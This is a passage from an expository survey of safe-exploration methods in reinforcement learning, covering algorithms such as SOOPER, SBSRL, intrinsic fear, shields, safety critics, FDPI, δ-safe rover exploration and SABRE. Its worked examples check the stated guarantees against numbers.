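In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) avoid the separate exploration phase. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. This policy must stay within the limit under all dynamics that seem possible at the outset. The learner tries its own new policy but switches to the conservative one when it risks exceeding the limit.

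Suppose the budget for an episode is 10, and the learner has used 4. It estimates that taking its next action and then handing over to the conservative policy would add at most 5. The total is 9, so it takes the action. Later it has used 6, and it estimates that the next action and the handover would add at most 4.5. The total of 10.5 exceeds the budget, so the conservative policy takes over. The new policy can therefore go to places that the conservative one would avoid, as long as the learner estimates that it can still hand over without exceeding the budget.

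The learner improves its policy by practicing in its model of the dynamics. In the model, an episode ends at the handover with a final reward equal to what the conservative policy would collect from that point in the worst case. This trains the new policy to avoid a handover whenever it can do better within the budget. A bonus for uncertain states also encourages exploration.

Under the smoothness assumptions, SOOPER stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. Its total regret over N episodes grows roughly as √N times a power of a quantity that measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. SOOPER's guarantee covers reward throughout learning, unlike ActSafe's.

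SOOPER stayed within the limit every time on five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those in the conservative policy's training, and it did at least as well as every rival method that also did so. Wendl and colleagues then tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires, with 60 control decisions a second. In five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice the conservative policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit during training.

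### Checking many possible worlds

Worst-case estimates can make a learner very cautious, and an exploration bonus needs tuning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that draws a set of possible dynamics at random instead of using worst-case estimates. It accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them, with a small extra margin. Instead of adding a bonus, it requires each episode to explore a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the most reward already explores enough, the learner uses it. Exploration ends once no safe policy can meet the minimum.

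SBSRL requires the designer to know that some policy is safe by a clear margin under all the dynamics that seem possible at first. It then stays within the limit with high probability and finishes exploring after a finite number of episodes. Its final policy is nearly as good as the best one it could reach through a continuous series of safe changes. Like SafeOpt, it isn't guaranteed to find a better policy that can be reached only by passing through unsafe ones.

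The safety proof requires at least one of the sampled worlds to be close to the real one, which can take a huge number of samples. Suppose a random sample has a chance of about 1 in 150 of being close enough for one variable, such as speed. For four such variables together, the chance is about 1 in 500 million, and a 95% chance of at least one good sample requires about 1.5 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

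In simulated pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in all five repetitions, while a version that checked only the average model broke it in both tasks. The researchers also trained a neural network version on recorded drives and ran it on a real race car in three repetitions. Here the limit applied to the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, so a light touch counted for less than a hard impact. The neural network version earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the limit. The car lost more energy in collisions with a version that used only the average estimate of that loss.

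### What zero violation rests on

A learner with zero violation can still fail often. If the limit is 0.10 crashes per episode, the learner may crash about a thousand times in ten thousand episodes without breaking the guarantee. A designer who wants no crashes would have to set the limit to zero, but no policy can average fewer than zero crashes, so the slack would also be zero. DOPE's regret bound then becomes infinite, and any mixture that includes a possibly dangerous policy fails the cautious test. The guarantee therefore suits failures that the designer can tolerate at some rate.

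Li and colleagues' rule mixes policies by coin toss, and the expected cost is within the limit when averaged over the toss. But if the toss picks the new policy, the true expected cost of that episode may be 0.11, which is over the limit.

Obtaining the safe starting policy may also involve failures. Failures in a simulator are harmless, but if the policy comes from recorded data or a warm-up period on a real machine, some failures may have happened before anyone began counting. ActSafe's 200,000 unprotected steps were simulated, but on a robot, any failures during them would need to be counted.

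Calibration is the hardest condition to check. Suppose the estimated cost is 0.06 and the true cost is 0.11, but an overconfident model gives a margin of 0.02 instead of 0.05. The cautious figure is then 0.08, and the learner approves an unsafe policy. The proofs for continuous systems rule this out by assuming a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, which engineers can rarely measure. With neural networks, the margin is usually the disagreement between several networks trained on the same data, and nothing guarantees that the true value lies within it. The race car results are encouraging, but they come from eight training runs on one kind of machine.

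Knowing the slack matters less. Li and colleagues show that a learner can run the safe policy until its estimated average cost is clearly below the limit. If the limit of 0.10 applies to one step per episode and the safe policy's true cost is 0.04, this takes about 23,000 episodes for 95% confidence over a million episodes. The learner keeps its guarantee of zero violation throughout.

If the learner doesn't know a safe policy either, it can search for one first. Li and colleagues show that the total violation then stays below a constant, however long the learner runs, provided that some policy is strictly below the limit. This is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' lower bound, which applies when every entry into an unsafe state counts in full. When the limit is on the average, starting without a safe policy adds a fixed amount of violation at the beginning, which may be large if even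 the safest policy is only slightly below the limit.

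## Why do neural-network learners repeat failures, and can they fail too rarely to learn?

R-max opens each deadly door in the corridor only once because its table still holds the result thousands of episodes later. In a neural network, training on other situations can make a correct estimate wrong, just as it can erase optimistic starting values, and the learner may then repeat the failure.

### How a network loses a failure

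Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* with a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. The player dies if it goes past either end. A good player climbs until it is near the right edge and steps back whenever it gets too close.

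A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action with a neural network, soon learns to do this and stops dying. But with more training, it drifts to a policy of always moving right and walks off the edge. Early in training, the stored experience contains many deaths, so the network gives a low value to moving right near the edge. Once the policy improves, new deaths become rare and the old ones drop out of the store, which holds only recent experience. Almost all the training data then come from safe positions, where moving right leads to more reward. As the network raises its estimates for moving right in those positions, its estimates for moving right near the edge also rise, because nothing corrects them.

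A larger store only delays this. Suppose a learner dies 1,000 times early on and then plays safely until it has taken ten million steps. If it keeps every step and trains on random batches of 32, only about one batch in 300 contains a death. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because its size makes no difference once the data contains no deaths. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the DQN ended up failing at a constant rate.

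### Learned fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to estimate the chance that a state will lead to death within a set number of steps. The learner permanently stores the last few states before each death and stores safe states separately. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of each, however rare deaths have become. When updating an action's value, it subtracts λF(s′), where F(s′) is the estimated danger of the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty.

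The penalty could make the learner too cautious, but the loss in reward is limited if the fear network is accurate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The penalty then lowers that policy's average score by at most λε per step. The policy that is best with the penalty has a penalized score at least as high, and removing the penalty can't lower its score, so its average reward is at most λε below the best policy's. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.005 for the λ of 0.5 used in Atari games. For the λ of 40 used in Adventure Seeker it is 0.4, a weak guarantee when rewards are at most 1 per step.

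In Adventure Seeker, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 attempts. On Cart-Pole, a warning five steps ahead often came too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues extended it to 20 steps. On Atari, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced deaths in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* it raised the score without reducing deaths. Replaying the deaths more often, without a fear network, did no better than the ordinary DQN. This suggests that the learner benefits from a separate estimate of the danger in the steps leading up to a death, and not only from seeing the death again.

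### A list of forbidden actions

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, record failures outside the network. Their *shield* is a list of catastrophic actions, each stored with the state in which the learner took it. The network still proposes actions, but the shield blocks a listed action in the state stored with it. The learner can therefore make each catastrophic choice at most once, as with the rule that drops a gambling machine at its first failure.

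This assumes that the states are discrete, that the list fits in memory, and that the learner can find out which action was the mistake. The last assumption is the hardest to meet when failures are delayed. With Castellano and colleagues' barrier function, the learner finds the mistake through repeated failures, but Shperberg and colleagues assume that the learner is told the mistake and suggest that a simulator or an accident investigation could identify it.

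The shield was tested in a grid where stepping on lava loses 1,000 points and reaching the goal gains 10. About 94% of episodes contain no lava, but it can be arranged in about 2 × 10^25 ways. The learner sees a code for the current arrangement instead of the lava itself, so it cannot apply what it learns in one arrangement to another. Only the learner with the shield consistently found the best policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Without the shield, the same algorithm usually learned to stand still, probably because repeated losses of 1,000 points outweighed a reward of 10. When ten learners shared one list, they found the best policy about ten times faster than with separate lists.

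Like any table, the list doesn't work when states vary continuously. A network could replace the list and recognize similar states, but Shperberg and colleagues point out that the network could repeat old mistakes or forbid safe actions. They suggest using a list for known mistakes and a network for similar ones.

### Critics that overestimate danger

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a network, called a *safety critic*, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. Because the network will make errors, the training tries to make it err on the side of caution. An extra training term raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two effects roughly cancel for actions the policy already takes often. Actions that are new to the policy get only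 the increase, which is the reverse of an exploration bonus, so they look dangerous until the learner has data on them.

The learner draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

(1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is above χ, the threshold is negative. No probability can be that low, so the learner always falls back on the action that looks least dangerous.

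The critic also influences training. Each update penalizes estimated danger and keeps the new policy close to the old one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γm/(1 − γ)².

Here Δ is how much the critic overestimates the added danger of the new policy's actions, δ limits how far one update can change the policy, and m is the largest average change in danger in any state. A larger Δ or a smaller δ lowers the bound.

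With the values from the experiments, however, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400m, and the proof allows m to be as large as 2. Guaranteeing a failure probability of χ would then require a Δ of about 28, which is impossible because the estimates are probabilities between 0 and 1. The formula shows which quantities matter, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

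The method was tested in simulation on two navigation tasks with traps, two block-pushing tasks with a robot arm, and a walking four-legged robot. It reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. Some of the earlier methods also reached failure rates near zero, but later in training.

Some failures remain because the learner starts with no knowledge of danger and is told only whether it has failed. Until it has failed a few times, the critic's estimates are poor, and an unsafe action can pass the test or be the best of 100 bad candidates. Even with χ set to zero, the learner failed quite a few times early on. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The walking robot started with a controller that could already stand, so the count excludes any falls while it learned to stand.

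Preventing failures also changes the data the learner collects. In an experiment in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a safe controller frequently took over from the learner, and the errors of the learner's value network grew during training. According to the paper, this happened because abrupt switches between the learner and the safe controller made the data harder for the network to fit.

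### The safety paradox

In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that training a safety critic can lead to a *safety paradox*: a safer policy produces fewer violations for the critic to learn from, so the critic's estimates get worse, which makes the policy less safe. Rewards have the opposite effect, because a learner that finds more of them also gets more data about how to find them.

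Their critic estimates a *feasibility function*,

F(x) = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation under the current policy. F is 1 in a state that already breaks the limit and 0 in a state from which the policy never will. In the experiments γ is 0.97, and a state counts as feasible if F is at most 0.1. A certain violation 10 steps ahead gives 0.74, but one 76 steps ahead gives slightly less than 0.1 and counts as feasible. So does a 10% chance of a violation on the next step with no danger afterwards.

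Suppose the learner estimates F by averaging γ^N over K runs from the same state. Yang and colleagues prove that the average relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ increases and γ^μ shrinks. Under their assumptions σ also increases, and both changes raise the bound.

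For example, a robot might start ten steps from a cliff edge and move one step towards it with probability p and otherwise one step away. The table compares a reckless policy with a somewhat safer one, using γ = 0.97 and 100 runs. The last row gives the exact root-mean-square error.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to the edge | 12.5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 34.6 |
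| Bound on the relative error | 1.8% | 521% |
| Typical relative error | 0.8% | 6.1% |

The safer policy is harder to evaluate, but by far less than the bound suggests. The bound's second term doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows, although the true error does. (Yang and colleagues give a similar example but multiply the variance by the square of the distance to the edge instead of by the distance. The correction doesn't change the direction of the effect.)

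The theorem also holds the number of runs fixed, so it doesn't account for the safer policy completing fewer runs in the same number of steps. In 5,000 steps, the reckless policy reaches the edge about 400 times and the safer one about 100 times. The safer policy's error is then about 16 times the reckless policy's, compared with 8 times when both complete the same number of runs.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. It requires a measure of distance to a violation that changes by a limited amount per step, and the time to cover the first part of that distance must be only weakly related to the time to cover the rest. In the states compared, each step must also have at least a 50% chance of bringing the learner closer to a violation. The theorem therefore compares policies that all tend toward failure. It doesn't cover a robot that usually stays safe and may never fail, because its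 average N is infinite.

If such a robot fails in 10% of episodes, 1,000 episodes contain about 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate is typically off by about a tenth of its value. If it fails in 0.1%, there is about one failure, and the error is typically as large as the rate itself. The absolute error is smaller at the lower rate, about 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. An error of 0.1 points matters to a learner that aims for no failures at all, but not to one that only has to keep its failure rate below 10%.

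### A policy that looks for violations

Yang and colleagues address this by training a second policy, called the dual policy, to break the limit as soon as possible. Their algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), extends the method in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The main policy maximizes reward where the critic predicts that its actions are feasible and minimizes danger elsewhere. The dual policy collects half of the samples, but only while the running average share of feasible states is above 0.95. The total number of samples doesn't change.

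The critic has to judge the main policy, so the learner must correct for data the dual policy collected. It weights each such sample by how much more or less likely the main policy was than the dual policy to take the same sequence of actions. If the main policy was half as likely to take each of ten actions, the weight is 1/1,024. Data from a dual policy that behaves too differently would therefore contribute almost nothing, and the algorithm limits the difference between the two policies. The limit is loose enough that the typical weight could shrink by a factor of about 150 per step, so the method probably relies on the policies staying closer than the limit requires.

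Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In some, a simple robot or car must reach a goal, push a box, press buttons or drive in a circle without breaking safety rules. In others, a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. Each task had five runs of two million steps. The table shows results from the last tenth of training on two tasks in which a small robot must avoid hazards. The cost is the average number of steps per episode that break a safety rule.

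| Method | Goal task: cost | Goal task: reward | Push task: cost | Push task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDPI | 0.09 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 22.7 |
| Same method without the dual policy | 0.61 | 26.5 | 0.78 | 19.1 |
| Fixed penalty (DSAC-T) | 0.58 | 24.7 | 0.38 | 21.1 |
| Adjustable penalty (SAC) | 0.09 | 14.7 | 2.27 | 14.5 |

FDPI had the lowest average cost across all 14 tasks, and its average reward was almost equal to the highest. On the push task, a fixed penalty had a slightly lower cost, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

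Further tests support the claim that the extra violations help. On eight tasks, activating the dual policy at a feasible share of 0.98 gave an average cost of 0.7% of that of PPO, which has no safety limit. Activating it at 0.90 reduced this to 0.1%, but activating it at 0.50 raised it to 2%, perhaps because too much of the data then came from the wrong policy. In four tasks, the critic's errors also clustered more tightly around zero with FDPI.

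The version without the dual policy still had sudden rises in cost near the end of training. Its store was large enough to keep every step of the run, so old violations did not drop out, unlike in Adventure Seeker. But they made up less than 1% of the data in nearly every task. Keeping all past failures is therefore not always enough, because they can become too small a share of the data to have much effect.

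### Which violations count

The reported costs almost certainly leave out the violations that the dual policy is designed to cause. Yang and colleagues don't say so directly, but in most tasks the store held about ten times as many violating samples with FDPI as without it. Since the store covers the whole run, FDPI must have broken the limit about ten times as often during training. Yet its reported cost is lower, even though the dual policy keeps adding violations throughout training, so the cost must describe the main policy alone.

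FDPI thus reduces failures after training by increasing them during training. Yang and colleagues state that they designed it for simulators, where violations do no damage, and that their goal is a safe final policy. Using it on a real robot would conflict with the goal of conservative safety critics, which is to reduce failures during learning.

The difference can be large. Suppose violating steps make up 1% of a two-million-step run without the dual policy and 10% with it. The dual policy adds 180,000 violations. If it later prevents 0.52 violations per episode, as on the goal task, the finished policy needs about 350,000 episodes to make up for them. This may be acceptable for a fleet of thousands of robots, but not for a single laboratory robot.

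### Stored and simulated failures

Stored failures can replace new ones if the danger stays the same and the learner can recognize it. The shield works in the lava grid because the same arrangements recur, so one learner's mistake can protect all the others. Stored failures are less useful when the policy changes, since a car that has learned to drive faster meets dangers that were absent from its old crashes. Yang and colleagues add that replaying old violations more often has limited value when there are very few.

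Simulated failures can make up for some of the missing real ones. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that has only recorded data with few or no violations. Such data can mislead it. For example, if a person stops a robot just before each collision, every recorded state is safe, even those from which the robot would have crashed without help. A learner that treats all these states as equally safe may drive the robot into the obstacle.

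The PROCO method trains a model of the robot's dynamics on the recorded data. A language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, with an extra margin of caution. PROCO then simulates a few steps ahead from recorded states and keeps the runs that end in a violation. The learner uses these runs to identify states that are still safe but lead to a violation.

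Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing all violations from the training data. They counted a policy as safe if it averaged at most ten violating steps per episode, a limit much higher than the costs in the FDPI experiments. FISOR, an existing method for learning from recorded data, was safe on none of the tasks by itself and on 15 with PROCO. But adding PROCO also reduced FISOR's average reward from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale set by the rewards in the original data, so PROCO achieved much of the added safety by sacrificing performance on the task.

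PROCO still used some real failures. Xue and colleagues kept 100 violating samples per task to check the language model's program, and safety got worse when they removed the checks against recorded data. The original recordings also contained violations, and deleting these may have left many samples from just before a failure. A carefully supervised robot would produce such samples less often.

Simulated failures are only as accurate as the model that generates them. Simulating further ahead made little difference in the speed-limit tasks, where the model was fairly accurate, but it made the policy less safe in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn. Xue and colleagues therefore simulate only a few steps and rely on the extra margin in the safety rule to detect an approaching violation sooner.

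A designer could also use a policy like FDPI's dual policy to look for violations only inside a learned model, not on the real robot. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for real-world learning that allows violations only in the model, as some model-based methods with safety guarantees do. Like the model of the autonomous helicopter, such a model needs data from near a crash, which a cautious robot rarely collects.

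## What happens when a failure cannot be undone?

Most of the learners discussed so far could try again after a failure, because the game restarted or someone repaired the robot. A rover that tips over on Mars has nobody to set it upright. Even if it could identify its mistake, it would have no later attempt to apply what it learned.

An environment is *ergodic* if the learner can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) says that in such an environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An environment with a trap, which the learner can never leave, is not ergodic. A crash is a trap, but a trap need not do any damage. A skier who descends into a valley with no lift is unhurt but stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel note that people tend to avoid traps while they practice. A novice flying a model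 helicopter, for example, keeps it low enough to land safely if switched off.

### Guarantees that assume a second chance

The guarantees for optimistic learners nearly all assume that mistakes are recoverable. *Learning When Not to Learn* lists the forms this assumption takes. For gambling machines, theorists assume that payouts are bounded, which limits the loss from one bad pull. The bound for UCBVI relies on resets, and the bound for UCRL2 relies on a finite diameter, which a single trap makes infinite. Kakade's count of mistakes needs no such assumption, but only because it is based on what the learner can still achieve from its present state, so nothing a robot does after it is wrecked counts as a mistake.

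The corridor shows how much learning depended on the reset. Suppose that death is permanent, and that a player who gets through can walk the corridor again for another point. A new player has to guess right at ten junctions in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. R-max, posterior sampling and random guessing all have this same chance, because a player that dies can't try again with what it learned. Over K walks, the best policy earns K points. A learner that enters the corridor earns K points with probability 1/1,048,576 and otherwise none, so its expected regret is about 0.999999K. A player that never opens a door survives but also earns nothing.

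A better algorithm would not help, because the doors look alike. *Learning When Not to Learn* describes an even simpler case, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss, and the learner can only guess which is which. Any useful guarantee therefore requires information that does not come from the learner's own failures.

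### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. Imagine that someone recalls the learner at a random moment while it explores. Its exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy then brings it back to its home state with probability at least δ:

P(the learner gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability covers the time of the recall, chance events in the environment, and the learner's uncertainty about which environment it is in. The designer chooses δ, and setting it to 1 would rule out almost any exploration because a freak accident is nearly always possible.

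They considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each. One definition lists the safe states and actions and forbids the rest. But whether an action is safe can depend on how often the learner takes it, so some actions can't be classed as simply safe or forbidden. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under a rover at each crossing. If the rover must get home with probability at least 0.9, it can cross ten times, counting the last trip home, but not eleven.

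Another idea is to require only that a way home exists, whatever the environment turns out to be. Suppose the way back splits into two tracks, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the rover doesn't know which is which. A way home exists, but the rover has only a 50% chance of taking it.

Averaging the possible environments into one and planning in that can overestimate the rover's chance of getting home. Suppose the way home leads up a slope that the rover can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. Its real chance of climbing the slope is 50%, however often it tries. In the averaged environment, though, each attempt works half the time, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%.

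Moldovan and Abbeel's own definition handles all three cases, but they prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a map. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions. On the map, the learner can leave each place only if a particular value is "yes", and it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

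They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The learner plans in the averaged environment after all, but subtracts a penalty whenever it relies on a move it is unsure about. If a move either always works or never works, and the probability that it works is p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. For a slope that the rover can climb with probability 0.8, the penalty is 0.32. Let v be the estimated chance of getting home. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 in the averaged environment, and otherwise the rover tries again, so

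v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6.

The estimate puts the risk of getting stuck at 40%, when the true risk is 20%. A learner that uses this condition refuses some safe moves but never accepts a move that falls short of the required level of safety under its beliefs. To plan, the learner first finds the best way home from every state. It then finds the exploration policy that collects the largest bonus while meeting the condition. The bonus can come from R-max or almost any other optimistic method.

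Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a height map of a 2-by-1-kilometer area of Mars, divided into 20-meter squares. A simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. It saw nearby terrain more accurately than distant terrain and explored for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell, measured by entropy.

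| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. Among the rovers with a requirement, the one with the loosest learned the most. A rover whose 98% requirement was checked in the plain averaged environment, without the penalty, did as badly as the rover with no requirement. Safe planning took about 6 seconds per step at the 98% level, compared with 1.6 seconds without a requirement.

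The guarantee is weaker than it may look because the rover replans after every step, takes its current position as the new home, and is allowed the same risk again. If each of 100 plans actually carried a 2% risk, the rover would have a 13% chance of surviving them all.

### Trying everything, including the ledge

A δ-safe learner leaves some places unexplored and may miss something good there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to miss nothing in the long run.

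The guarantee is *strong asymptotic optimality*, which requires the gap V⋆ − V to shrink to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. V⋆ is the best average future reward the agent could get from its present situation, and V is the average it will actually get, with rewards between 0 and 1 and later rewards discounted. The environment may have infinitely many states and rules that change over time, and it never resets. The guarantee is much weaker than low regret, because an agent caught in a trap can satisfy it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

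The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, an assumption called "No Heaven". Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it, meaning that it never again gets a recognizable opportunity with more than a negligible chance of bringing the event about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the latter state "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some means of destroying itself.

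The proof first shows that the agent tries every sequence of actions that a program can specify infinitely often. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a ledge, has jumped off five times, and never jumps again. Imagine another environment that matches the real one exactly until the sixth jump and gives the maximum reward from then on. Because the agent never makes that jump, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. In the imagined environment it is always one jump away from maximal reward, and by the No Heaven assumption it is receiving less than that. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore jump a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on.

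If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 jumps and at most about 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can avoid near-certain destruction only if the ledge stops being available. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. Their result applies to opportunities that recur regularly.

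### Is exploration to blame, or the guarantee?

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether someone who jumped from high enough would start to fly. It seemed unlikely, but the only way to be sure was to jump. The theorem concerns agents that, unlike most people, cannot leave such doubts unresolved.

The proof depends on environments that nothing in the agent's experience supports, such as the one in which the sixth jump leads to paradise. An agent that considers these very unlikely can ignore them, but it then loses the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a Bayesian agent, which maximizes its average reward according to its current beliefs. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A gamble gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 at every step afterwards, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of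 0.9, trying the gamble once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the date never comes is now 102/103, and another try has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent never gambles again, accepting a chance of about 1% that it is missing something better.

Cohen and colleagues consider such behavior reasonable, and the theorem seems to be a much stronger argument against the guarantee than against exploration. The theorem doesn't specify how soon the destruction comes. The word "incapacitated" is also harsher than the mathematics warrants, because an agent that moved away from the ledge for good, or put up a railing, could also count as having lost access to it.

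Still, a weaker guarantee does not remove the danger by itself. If the designer knows that the environment has fixed rules and no randomness, the agent needs to try each action only once, but even one try of a fatal action is fatal. The agent therefore has to avoid some actions entirely, and it needs a way to identify them without trying them.

### Learning from the neighbors

In many physical tasks, similar states are about equally dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses this similarity in an algorithm called SafeMDP. It extends SafeOpt, which tunes machine settings without failures, to learners that have to travel from one state to another. Each state has an unknown safety value that must not fall below a threshold, and the learner takes noisy measurements of the values in the states it visits.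 Suppose the threshold is 0 and the value can change by at most 1 per meter. If the value at one spot is at least 3, every spot within 3 meters is safe, and the learner can classify those spots as safe without visiting them.

SafeMDP visits a state only if it can show that the state is safe, that it can get there through safe states, and that it can get back. It uses optimism only to choose among these states, by selecting those where the highest plausible measurement would extend the safe region. It then visits the most uncertain of them.

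With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has found everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. For this guarantee, the designer must supply a safe starting area, a limit on how fast safety can change, and full knowledge of where each action leads. The guarantee covers only what the learner can reach by safe steps. It would not help in the corridor, where the learner can infer nothing about a door from its neighbors.

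Turchetta and colleagues also tested SafeMDP on terrain from Mars, an area of 120 by 70 meters with a crater and a steep hill. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements. A version that checked slopes without checking for a way back soon got stuck. A version that ignored slopes drove over the edge of the crater and then attempted an unsafe move. The test used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires, so the guarantee does not cover it, but the result shows that the method can work with less caution.

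### Practicing somewhere harmless

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) introduces ASE (analogous safe-state exploration) with the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Before that walk, it made sense to practice on a rope a few feet off the ground. In ASE, the designer tells the learner which situations correspond and how far they could differ. For instance, a step on the low rope changes the walker's position just as the same step on the high rope would. The learner can then apply data from one situation to the other. A player with a practice corridor, laid out like the real one but with the deadly doors locked instead, could make its 15 mistakes there and then walk the real corridor without opening a deadly door.

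ASE computes an optimistic policy, but follows it only if it can show that every state the policy might reach is safe. Otherwise, it explores safe situations that correspond to the uncertain ones along that route. It does not investigate dangers elsewhere. This resembles Massiani and colleagues' finding that a learner needs information only about the dangers its controller would encounter.

Unlike SafeMDP, ASE can be used when the results of actions are random and not known in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never takes a dangerous action. The number of steps at which it is more than ε worse than the best safe policy is also bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Roderick and colleagues stress that the safety guarantee covers the entire run. An algorithm that is safe only with some fixed high probability at each step will eventually fail if it runs for long enough.

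This guarantee requires strong assumptions. The learner must start with a set of safe actions, and the designer's analogies must be close enough to establish a safe way back from each new place. The learner must also know a minimum probability for anything that can happen. Otherwise, no number of tries would rule out a rare disaster. If the minimum is one in a million, the learner needs about three million tries to be 95% sure of seeing any particular possible result.

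### Asking someone who knows

A designer can also let the learner ask a person which actions are safe. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) give the example of a cleaning robot that mustn't roll down the stairs or over electrical cords. Between cleaning sessions, the robot can show its owner situations it has seen and ask whether a certain action would be safe there, and the owner answers yes or no.

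The SABRE algorithm starts with a collection of possible safety rules, one of which is correct. Each answer eliminates the rules that disagree with it. The robot takes an action only if all the remaining rules permit it, and otherwise does something known to be safe, such as standing still. If the robot asked only about doubtful situations it happened to meet while cleaning, there would be no limit on how long it took to learn the rule or how many questions it asked. SABRE therefore spends whole sessions looking for situations on which the remaining rules disagree, using only policies that are certain to be safe.

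The robot is certain never to take an unsafe action during training, provided that the answers are right and the correct rule is in the collection. With high probability, its final policy is also within ε of the best safe one. The number of questions grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε, while the number of sessions grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least a hundred times as many sessions but only a few times as many questions. In the corridor, a player who knows that each junction has one good door could avoid ever dying by asking an average of 2.25 questions per junction, or 22.5 in all.

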